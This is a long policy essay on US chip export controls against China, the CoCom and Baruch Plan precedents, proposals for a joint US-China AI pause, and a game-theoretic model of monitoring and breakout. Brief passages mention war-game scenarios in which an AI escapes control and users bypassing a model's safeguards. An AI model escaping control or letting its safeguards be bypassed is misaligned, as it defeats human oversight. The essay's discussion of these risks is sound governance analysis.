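American controls are only part of why Nvidia left the Chinese market. In December 2025 the Trump administration said it would allow sales to China of the H200, a chip far better than anything Huawei could offer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then allowed case-by-case licences, with a cap on volume. Tom's Hardware reported that no H200s had shipped despite orders. Washington required buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing had told its companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad.

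McGuire had expected H200 sales to matter a great deal, because three million of them in 2026 would have given China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. He also thought China's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. Beijing's response to the H200 suggests instead that it will accept a shortage to build up its own supplier, though it may still have been holding out for something better. Conditional supply then fails early, because a seller cannot attach safety rules to chips that the buyer's government keeps out.

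### Rented and diverted chips

Chinese companies have still wanted Nvidia chips, and until November 2026 they could legally rent them abroad. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley gives this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore train a model in Malaysia on chips it could not legally import. Diversion is a separate problem, in which someone illegally moves the chips themselves to a forbidden buyer.

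The Singaporean company Megaspeed rented computing power in South-East Asian data centres to Chinese customers, and American investigators suspect that it also diverted chips to China. According to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company together with Singaporean police. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. The two departments refer to criminal conduct that "may have occurred", so the diversion remains an allegation.

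In November 2025, after that year's ban, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, according to Malaysian trade records reported by Bloomberg (Stanciuc 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Bloomberg also found that Nvidia, in figures it gave American officials, undercounted the chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners by 50,000. Nvidia told the officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. The United States did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until November 2026 (Bonifacic 2026, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*).

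The case is awkward for compute governance because it happened within the shared supply chain. An American company designed the chips and friendly countries hosted them, yet the company's records were still off by tens of thousands of chips. Chip registries and on-chip monitoring might do better, but current controls rely heavily on sellers to know their customers.

The United States tightened its chip export rules twice in 2026. In May it confirmed that the licence requirement for advanced chips covers the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule on rented chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on publication on 19 November. Data centres that were already serving the affected customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027,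 to obtain a licence.

The rule has three main parts:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will supply a significant volume of compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that starts serving such customers later needs a licence too.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, because Washington sees a high risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.
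- Foundries and packaging firms have fewer ways to show that a chip they make for certain foreign designers falls outside the controls.

A "significant" volume means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The limit equals about 760 H100s, or 220 of Nvidia's newer B300s, based on chip specifications from Epoch AI. Megaspeed's November 2025 shipment alone was about 80 times the limit.

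The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so an operator might keep its Chinese customers below the limit at each of several unlinked sites. That would be of little use for training a large model, which needs closely connected chips, but it could be enough for running copies of a finished one. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media, so operators may have to find out what their customers are computing as well as who they are.

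Singapore, one of the first signatories of Pax Silica, now needs American permission for chips it could previously buy freely. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) reports that Malaysia is considering its own law to oversee data centres, and that a former deputy trade minister there expects the American rule to reduce demand for AI computing across the region. Governments in this position have a reason to want a second supplier, but so far Huawei can barely serve its customers at home, which limits how far these governments can turn to China.

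Beijing had already steered Chinese companies towards using their Nvidia chips abroad, and Washington's rule now restricts large operations there. Unless Washington grants many licences, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers will become the main legal source of chips for Chinese companies that want to train large models.

### The precedent of CoCom

Western governments have previously run a technology embargo against a rival with its own industry. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, restricted sales to the Soviet bloc and China from 1949 to 1994. It eventually had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. The members never signed a treaty, but their officials met in Paris and agreed on lists of arms, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses, which each government enforced under its own law. A member that wanted to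 sell a listed item to a target country could request an exception, which any other member could veto.

The Soviet Union made its own computers throughout the period of CoCom's export controls. From the late 1960s the Soviet bloc built a family of machines that copied the design of IBM's System/360, but they stayed years behind their Western counterparts. It is hard to tell how much the controls contributed to this lag, since central planning and the decision to copy would have held Soviet computing back anyway. Still, the case shows that a rival can have its own industry for decades without catching up.

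A single illegal sale could undermine CoCom's controls. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could shape large submarine propellers precisely enough to make them quieter. The Norwegian state arms maker Kongsberg supplied the computer controls. The export papers falsely described the equipment as simpler machines that CoCom allowed. An employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom in 1985, and it became a public scandal in 1987. American officials blamed the machines for quieter Soviet submarines, although the submarines had begun to improve before the machines arrived. Congress imposed three-year sanctions on the companies, and Japan tightened its export law.

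As with the propellers, enforcement against Huawei's dealings with TSMC came after the goods had been delivered. Epoch AI reports that Huawei got around American controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. McGuire estimates that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024. Huawei's 910C chip uses two dies, so these would be enough for up to 1.5 million chips, almost twice Huawei's output in 2025.

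CoCom closed in March 1994 because the Soviet Union's collapse had left its members without a common enemy, and they wanted to trade with Russia and include it in a new system. The Wassenaar Arrangement began work in 1996 with Russia as a founding member. It does not include China, and it names no target. Members agree on lists and exchange information about certain sales and refusals, but each decides for itself what to license, and no other member can veto its sales. Changing the lists takes consensus, which has been much harder to reach since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

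Wassenaar was therefore of little use to Washington for a chip embargo. The United States acted alone in October 2022, then pressed Japan and the Netherlands to restrict chipmaking equipment as well. The Cairo Review essay describes both countries as unwilling. The partners' controls still differ. According to Epoch AI, they cover the American company Lam Research's tools for etching vertical connections through a chip but not those of its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron. Bills in the US Senate would compel allies to match American restrictions, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

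Today's coalition has fewer sellers to watch than CoCom did during the Cold War, because so few firms make the critical tools. But compliance costs those firms more, because China is a far more important customer for them than the Soviet Union ever was. The political agreement to restrict sales may therefore break down while China still depends on their tools.

CoCom offers little support for using a chokepoint to enforce safety rules. Some sales did come with conditions. For example, two large British computers went to a Soviet physics institute at Serpukhov in the early 1970s with safeguards against military use. But the Soviet Union accepted limits on its nuclear weapons through treaties, which it negotiated as an equal while the embargo continued.

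### Whether controls preserve leverage or hasten separation

McGuire argues for keeping the controls because compute is the only part of AI in which the United States has a large advantage over China. He sees Huawei's weakness as evidence that the controls work. Epoch AI also concludes that they have made it much harder, slower and more expensive for Huawei to compete. If Epoch's projections are right, Washington will have more and better chips to bargain with than China until at least 2030.

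The Cairo Review essay argues that the controls do more harm than good. China retaliated by restricting critical minerals and rare earths. The essay also argues that worldwide safety rules are impossible without China, and that trying to contain China has blocked progress towards them. Another worry is that Beijing might act against Taiwan if it believed American companies were using Taiwanese chips to approach a decisive advantage. Jensen Huang said that American export policy had "already largely backfired", though Nvidia had a commercial interest in selling to China.

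Part of the disagreement is about what China would have done without the controls. Beijing was pursuing self-sufficiency in semiconductors well before 2022, so the controls did not create that aim. They probably made it more urgent for Chinese companies, which had preferred Nvidia. According to Epoch AI, the switch to domestic chips could sustain itself, because Chinese developers who move their work to Huawei's Ascend chips find faults in the software and help fix them, which makes the chips more attractive to the next developer. Lifting the controls later would not reverse this.

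The controls can therefore both keep China behind and hasten separation. The delay comes first, and most of the loss of American leverage comes later, perhaps after 2030. A government that wanted to trade chips for safety commitments would do best to try while Huawei is short of memory chips.

Washington has shown little sign of using its leverage in this way. ABC News reported that President Trump suggested his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China during a fragile trade truce. If so, Washington put off enforcement to keep relations calm and got no safety commitment in return.

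It is also unclear what Washington could offer. Buying finished American chips would keep China dependent, which is presumably why Beijing has limited their use at home. Huawei needs memory and lithography machines, but these would also help it do without American chips and so avoid any safety conditions attached to chip sales.

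## Proposals for a pause agreed by the United States and China

For a joint pause, the United States and China would have to accept the same limits at the same time and hold everyone else to them. Such a pause would not depend on an American lead or a Chinese shortage of chips. Two groups have described in detail how the two governments might do this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, published a draft agreement in November 2025. The AI Futures Project followed in July 2026 with a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. Both groups want to delay *superintelligence*, AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task, until someone knows how to make it safe.

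### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* lays out a year-by-year scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it otherwise would have. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, explained its design at length in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

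The deal begins in 2029. Each country declares its AI chips, and both stop training new models for about six months while engineers install monitoring equipment. Next, according to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments tell chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and they move existing chips into data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect.

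Training then resumes under total research transparency. Companies publish their architectures, their training methods and a running record of what their research clusters are doing. Customers' conversations stay private. The model weights also stay private, because a hidden project could use them and anyone could remove their safeguards. The two governments set a ceiling on capability and raise it together.

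Around 2035, models reach the level of the best human experts and the governments pause again, for about five years. Kokotajlo thinks models at this level would be strong enough to transform the economy but weak enough to control inside guarded data centres. Vast numbers of these models work on alignment during the pause, which can continue past 2040 if they haven't solved it by then.

Chip factories keep running throughout the pause, so a country that broke the deal in the 2030s could resume the AI race with far more compute than it had in 2029. Plan A's remedy is to let each power disable the other's new data centres, an arrangement called *mutually assured compute destruction*. New chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival. The United States would also build its new data centres in Mongolia, within reach of Chinese forces, and China would build its own in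 Canada. If the deal collapsed, each power would move to seize the other's data centres, but the owners would destroy their own chips first, according to a scenario passage reproduced in *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*.

Under Plan A, each government regulates its own companies, and there is no world regulator. A government that objects to what a foreign company is doing can complain, threaten tariffs or, as a last resort, destroy the compute. Kokotajlo wants the last resort to be very damaging to any government that uses it, so that none uses it over a trade dispute.

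### The MIRI draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last decades. It would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps of a computation. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. People could keep using models like it, but nobody could train another at that scale.

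Outside monitored sites, nobody could cluster chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one. Training a banned model on a hidden cluster just under the limit would therefore be very slow.

Better training methods would make these limits less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run at the lower threshold could produce a model as capable as one trained at the upper threshold today. The agreement therefore also bans research that would make general models more capable or make monitoring harder. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people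 have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

Under Plan A, companies publish nearly all of their research so that each power can see what the other's companies are doing, whereas the MIRI draft requires governments to suppress dangerous research. Publication should make the two powers less afraid of each other, but it also reveals the methods to every country outside the deal.

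An Executive Council would govern MIRI's agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The council could admit others, but Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say over the terms so that the agreement can change quickly. The halt would end once certain conditions were met, which might include a multi-year record of success in alignment research.

| | Plan A | MIRI draft |
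|---|---|---|
| Who must join | the US and China first, then every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain | the US and China first, then as many countries as possible |
| Who settles disputes | governments, by bargaining case by case | the Executive Council |
| Who enforces | each government at home; the rival can destroy new data centres | the coalition, through export controls, sanctions and, if needed, disruption of a project |
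| What the US gives up | its lead in algorithms, much of its lead in compute, sole control of new data centres | its technological lead, frontier training, some secrecy |
| What China gives up | secret research, the hope of equal compute, sole control of new data centres | the chance to overtake, frontier training, some secrecy |

Kokotajlo says that under Plan A the United States gives up its lead in algorithms and keeps its lead in compute. It does keep that lead, but its advantage over China shrinks from ten to one to less than two to one. Tom Davidson reports in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that, in the scenario, the United States has 80 percent of the world's AI compute before the deal, China has 8 percent and everyone else has 12 percent. By 2040 the shares are 35, 20 and 45 percent.

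### Steps that need two dominant powers

Both proposals replace a single dominant coalition with two powers that together dominate everyone else. Alexander thinks control of the chip supply would be easy, because every important company and factory is in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". Other countries would join as observers with almost no vote, which he calls a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary. Kokotajlo, by contrast, says the deal cannot stay bilateral for long, because other countries will build AI too and much of the chip supply chain is on their territory.

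Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably reach the frontier in a couple of years. They expect the two powers to attract nearly every other state with offers of security and access to AI, and to pressure the rest.

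Pressure on other countries to comply would fail first if the two powers did not act together. If a member of the Chinese-led group began a forbidden training run and China declined to punish it, American sanctions would hurt, but the country could still turn to China for money and, once Huawei has enough to export, for chips. A council of the two powers would not help, because neither could outvote the other.

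In Plan A, the threat to destroy compute could fail in the same circumstances. Davidson points out that fear of retaliation, which prevents a first strike in nuclear deterrence, would here discourage a country from punishing a cheat, because the punishment is itself a strike. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres only by losing its own. To stop the Americans from rebuilding, it might also have to destroy their chip factories and robots, and lose its own in return.

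Failure would then be worse than having made no deal. In the scenario, compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Davidson would prefer to freeze construction of chip factories and data centres and let software improve slowly, because if the deal failed, new compute would take a long time to build.

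Kokotajlo calls that a very reasonable alternative. On the threat itself, he replies that a sufficiently frightened government will destroy the compute whatever the consequences, and that a government that holds back presumably thinks the danger is modest. This argument depends on governments judging the danger correctly, but his own greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve something that is in fact very dangerous.

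A third power at the frontier, such as Europe in Davidson's example, causes a different problem. Some European data centres would presumably be within reach of the United States and the others within reach of China. The United States could no longer disable all of Europe's compute by itself and would have to trust China to disable the rest. China and Europe could also break the deal together, and the United States could not stop them.

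Plan A makes this more likely. By 2040, countries other than the two founders hold 45 percent of the compute, more than the United States does, and they can read all the published research. Plan A spreads compute and research deliberately, to prevent one or two governments or companies from controlling the most capable AI. But by the time the long pause ends, the founders have largely lost the joint dominance that makes the deal possible in 2029. The MIRI draft would preserve that dominance for longer by keeping chips and methods scarce, but it would also let two governments control everyone else's access to them. In one of the AI Futures Project's war games, an American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping, while Europe tried and apparently failed to prevent it.

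### Whether the two governments would sign

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that a shared danger does not produce a bargain. The concessions that would attract Beijing, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. Monitoring can detect violations, but it gives neither government a reason to keep accepting the rules as the balance of power changes.

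Friedman also doubts that either state could do what Plan A requires. An American president would have to direct private laboratories and bind later administrations, although Congress controls spending and treaties need the Senate's consent. China can direct its companies but is poorly suited to open auditing, especially of anything close to its military. In Friedman's summary, Plan A assumes that each country has the strengths of both systems.

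Kokotajlo replies that the terms are open to bargaining. A reader who finds the deal too generous to China can take something out or ask for something in return. This is a fair reply, but it does not show that any version would satisfy both sides. Salib argues that China will refuse any terms that leave it permanently in second place, and American politics may rule out the terms most generous to China.

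His better reply is that people are bad at predicting which policies will become possible. He notes that the Trump administration moved quickly from opposing all sorts of AI regulation to blocking the deployment of a Claude model over fears that users could bypass its safeguards. The project has run about 100 war games. The United States and China agreed on a shutdown in quite a few of them, but usually too late, after an AI had escaped control. War games are weak evidence of how governments would act, but these at least suggest that a frightening incident affects the chances of a deal more than careful drafting.

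China may not see the need for a deal. In the scenario, it signs because it is behind and expects to fall further behind. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that such a confident country, ahead in batteries, power plants and industrial robots, would accept one of the most invasive deals in history to avoid a decline it doesn't expect. Kokotajlo agrees that Chinese leaders probably think time is on their side and don't take loss of control very seriously. A Plan A co-author replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. This is sensible, but it means the two governments may want a deal at different times.

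The same essay criticises Plan A for having no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that learn while in use. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees. The essay questions whether a government would let a rival cripple its economy before it knows how the two would resolve disagreements. It adds that radar can detect missiles in the air, but judging whether an AI project had become dangerous would require a panel of experts, who would disagree. The author from the project invited better proposals and maintained that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present. MIRI's council gives the two powers a place to meet, but it also has no way to break a tie.

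Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own reasons to resist a deal. Friedman complains that Plan A treats them as a side issue, although they make the chips and chipmaking machines it is supposed to control. They would bargain over security guarantees, exemptions and lost sales. Taiwan is in the most awkward position, since Beijing would hardly accept it as a signatory and Taiwan's chip industry is a large part of its value to Washington. Canada and Mongolia appear in the plan mainly as convenient sites for data centres.

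Kokotajlo responds that other countries will volunteer to host a great power's data centres if Canada refuses, because hosting would bring them money and leverage. He expects the United States and China to consult others from the start and bring them in over a year or two. But if hosts and suppliers have leverage, the two powers can no longer control them tightly, and the negotiation has many more than two parties. Japan and the Netherlands were reluctant to follow US controls on chipmaking equipment even when China was not part of the negotiations.

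Chatham House, the London think tank, believes that both powers now find enforceable terms untenable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist now, and propose to build up to it in stages. MIRI's later *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) finds encouragement in speeches by Xi and Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, but speeches about governance fall far short of agreeing to inspections. DigiChina's *Forum* describes the July 2026 conference in Shanghai, where Xi gave one of those speeches, as a venue for Beijing to pitch its own model of global AI development while the two countries traded cybersecurity measures against each other's frontier models.

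Plan A proposes a deal that its authors do not expect to happen. The summary accompanying the 80,000 Hours interview gives their probability as 5 to 20 percent for Plan A "or something like it". Friedman reports 3 to 15 percent from individual authors, perhaps for a narrower definition, and a 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman's figures together imply a roughly 2 to 8 percent chance that the deal happens and lasts a decade without serious impairment. Even if the deal happens, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent risk of total catastrophe, which he compares to Russian roulette. He defends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

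Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same, because an offer is more believable from a government that has already made sacrifices at home. Friedman also favours starting small, with hotlines, limited inspections of civilian data centres and shared tests for particular dangers.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

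In 1946 the United States offered to put its most powerful technology, atomic energy, under international control. Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by President Truman, presented the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines to reactors, and would license and inspect the rest. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of its stock, but only after the system of control was working.

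Much of this came from a report that Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal had overseen that spring, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its main technical author. The report proposed spreading the authority's plants among many countries, so that a government that seized the plants on its territory would alarm the others without gaining much advantage. Plan A's data centres in Mongolia and Canada serve a similar purpose. Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them.

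Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each government would punish violations under its own law, and the veto would remain. In practice the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, during the talks. On 31 December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a version of the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, and by 1948 the talks had stalled. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

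One explanation for the failure is the American terms. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to surveyors and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs and would always know how to make more. Acheson later wrote that Baruch's provisions on punishment were almost certain to prevent Soviet acceptance. If he was right, fairer terms might have worked. Both AI proposals offer fairer terms, because their limits apply to both powers from the start and neither power can outvote the other.

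Others think no terms would have produced an agreement. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb project in August 1945, and the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) portrays him as determined to end the American monopoly. A country that is behind but expects to catch up has little reason to accept control, and Kokotajlo describes Beijing's present attitude in similar terms. The historian Barton Bernstein concluded in 1974 that neither government was willing to take the risks that the other needed it to take. If Bernstein is right, better monitoring would help by reducing how much each side has to risk.

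The Soviet bomb project continued throughout the talks, which favours the second explanation, but the Americans never tested the first by offering equal terms. Either way, the Baruch Plan is a better guide to offers made from a large lead than to bargains between near-equals. Its failure is strongest as evidence against AI deals in which Washington keeps its advantage until China has proved its good faith.

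Other suppliers were also a difficulty in 1946, even though the United States was the dominant power and the supplier in question was its closest ally. Britain had helped to build the bomb, but an American law of August 1946 cut it off from further cooperation, and in January 1947 the British government secretly decided to make its own.

In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly sponsored the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both already had large arsenals, which the treaty let them keep in return for a vague promise to negotiate disarmament. Most countries eventually joined, although India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and France and China stayed out until 1992. The treaty shows that two rivals can cooperate to restrain other countries, but an AI pause would also require the United States and China to restrain themselves, before either had built the AI they feared.

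## How long an agreed pause can hold as rivals become equal

If the United States and China agreed to pause, each would need to know that it could respond in time if the other cheated. A *breakout* is a secret advance by a party to the pause, and the *response window* is the time the other side has to detect and counter it before it succeeds. Gan, whose catch-up formula describes a leader that pauses alone, also models a pause agreed by two countries. In that model, the pause can hold only for a limited time, which is generally shorter the more equal the countries are.

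Stopping together is attractive mainly because the pause can last longer. In Gan's simulation, a leader that pauses alone must restart after 12 months or let the follower overtake. The chance of global catastrophe is 29 percent with that solo pause and 27 percent with a joint pause of the same length, but a 24-month joint pause lowers it to 7 percent. These figures assume, as before, that the first country to finish ends the danger from both. Without that assumption, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is 79 percent.

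### The agreement game

In Gan's game, each of two governments decides whether to pause or to advance in secret. A country gains 1 unit if it survives and another 4 if it has full control over what follows. The two countries share control equally if both pause or both advance, but if only one advances, it gets full control. Advancing subtracts 0.8 units from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A catastrophe is more likely when more countries advance, and it wipes out the gains from survival and control but not these deductions.

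| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause (*C*) | 10% | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the rival doesn't respond (*T*) | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both race (*R*) | 40% | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances (*S*) | 20% | 0.6 |

If both countries pause, for example, each has a 90 percent chance of keeping 3 units (1 for survival and 2 for half of the control). That is worth 2.7 units on average, or 2.5 after subtracting the loss of 0.2. Both countries prefer this to a race, which gives each of them 1.0. But if one pauses, the other gets 3.2 by advancing and only 2.5 by pausing. If one advances, the other gets 1.0 by advancing and only 0.6 by pausing. Each therefore does better by advancing whatever the other does, so without monitoring they race.

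Monitoring makes a breakout less attractive. Let *m* be the average number of times a month that monitoring would uncover a breakout in progress, and *w* the response window in months. If a finding comes within the window, the other government restarts its own programme, and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. The threat to restart is believable because racing is worth 1.0 to the government that kept its word and waiting is worth only 0.6. The chance that no finding comes in time is *e*^(−*mw*), so a government keeps to the pause if

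*C* ≥ *e*^(−*mw*) *T* + (1 − *e*^(−*mw*)) *R*

Equivalently, *m* must be at least *ξ*/*w*, where *ξ* = ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)] measures how tempting a breakout is. With Gan's payoffs, *ξ* = ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383.

Both countries must also be willing to pay for the monitoring. Each pays *η* for every unit of *m*, and it refuses if the bill exceeds what it gains by cooperating instead of racing. An agreement is therefore possible only if

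*ξ*/*w* ≤ *m* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/*η*

Gan sets *η* at 27. The gain from cooperating is 1.5, so neither country will agree to more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. Dividing 0.383 by this limit gives 6.89 months, the shortest response window that can support an agreement.

When the pause begins, the leader has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the follower. Monitoring then needs to produce only 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average, to deter cheating. That rate would catch a cheat in time in only 32 percent of cases, but the loss from being caught is large enough to make cheating unprofitable. Even with the most monitoring the countries would accept, a breakout at the start would still go unanswered about half the time. A government comparing gains and losses might accept those odds, but they would do little to reassure anyone who thinks a single breakout could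 be fatal.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The monitoring cost covers only resources, not the secrets a country might lose to inspectors. Counting those secrets would shorten the agreement or prevent it. Even when the condition holds, the game only shows that cooperation is possible, because two governments that expect each other to cheat will still race.

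### Why the window shrinks during a pause

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and keeps growing during the pause. The capability gap stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more chips to close it with.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Payoff from cooperating, less monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
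| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter a breakout at month 24, but it would cost so much that both countries would rather race.

How long the agreement holds depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. At half the cost, it holds until month 31.8, close enough to the end of Gan's 36-month pause that a later breakout could not succeed before the leader's scheduled restart. At double the cost, no agreement can start. If a government needs two months to restart its programme after a finding, the agreement ends eight months earlier. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement also ends earlier, in month 10.9.

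These results support limiting chips as well as training. Under Plan A, chip factories keep running through a pause of about five years, far longer than Gan's baseline allows. If the two countries also froze their stock of compute, the window in Gan's model would start out longer than 12 months and would stop shrinking. The 12-month figure assumes that the follower's compute keeps growing while it catches up. Better training methods discovered in secret could still shorten the window.

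An agreement can also last longer if cooperation becomes more valuable. Suppose both countries commit to the same safety research and monitors can check that they do it. Gan's simulation suggests that this would cut the risk of catastrophe in a 36-month joint pause by about a third, which in the game raises the payoff from cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Breaking out becomes less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so a window of 5.44 months is enough and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. The gain would disappear if the extra inspections raised the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

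The agreement can fail if a race is either too dangerous or not dangerous enough. The chance of catastrophe if both countries race is 40 percent in the game but 80 percent in Gan's simulation. At 80 percent, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather wait than race, so its threat to restart would deter nobody. Once safety research has made a race survivable enough for that threat to be credible, the agreement can hold, from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the chance is 28 percent, the countries gain too little from cooperating, and the agreement lasts only a few days.

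This complicates Kokotajlo's defence of Plan A. He suggested that a government unwilling to punish a cheat presumably thinks the danger is modest, but in Gan's game a government may hold back because it thinks the danger is enormous. Plan A's punishment is to destroy the rival's compute, which might end the race, whereas resuming one's own AI development would only mean joining it. But destroying compute risks the retaliation that worries Davidson.

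### When the follower no longer depends on the leader

Fragmentation can shorten an agreement by making the follower self-sufficient. Gan's baseline follower depends mostly on copying the leader, and copying slows as the gap closes. A follower that relies on its own research doesn't slow down this way and benefits more from each new chip. Gan tests several followers that are six months behind but copy less and do more of their own research, as well as cases where the two countries are equal in both compute and capability.

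| The two countries when the pause begins | Window at the start (months) | Agreement lasts until |
|---|---|---|
| Six months apart; 81% of the follower's progress is copied | 12.0 | month 18.9 |
| Six months apart; 61% copied | 9.1 | month 8.0 |
| Six months apart; 41% copied | 7.6 | month 2.5 |
| Six months apart; nothing copied, half the leader's compute | 6.0 | never starts |
| Six months apart; nothing copied, equal compute | 4.4 | never starts |
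| Equal; a six-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | never starts |
| Equal; a nine-month lead is decisive | 9.0 | month 5.7 |
| Equal; a twelve-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | month 12.4 |
| Equal; an eighteen-month lead is decisive | 18.0 | month 22.8 |

A follower with as much compute as the leader closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months. Deterring it requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the baseline, which is more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could start, because a window of 3.45 months would then be enough. By Gan's formula, however, the agreement would last only about five months.

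Separation alone does not have this effect, because a follower that can't replace the methods it loses falls further behind. If the follower copies nothing, an agreement can start with a smaller lag when the follower has much less compute. Gan calculates that the follower must be at least 11.6 months behind if it has as much compute as the leader, 7.3 months if it has half as much, and 4.9 months if it has a quarter as much.

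The same formula gives 2.9 months for a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute, which is roughly China's position by the estimate cited earlier. Raschka puts China's best open-weight model three months behind, so an agreement could only just begin, and any copying would shorten the window further. The comparison is rough because Gan's model starts after AI has automated machine learning engineering. But it suggests a pause would depend heavily on China's shortage of chips, which may not last.

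Between countries that are equal in capability and compute, a country that cheats moves ahead at once. How long an agreement can hold then depends on how large a lead must be before it is *decisive*, meaning that the country behind can no longer recover its position. Gan measures this lead in months of full-speed progress. If a six-month lead is decisive, an agreement can never start, because six months is less than the critical window of 6.89 months. If a lead must reach twelve months to be decisive, the agreement lasts until month 12.4.

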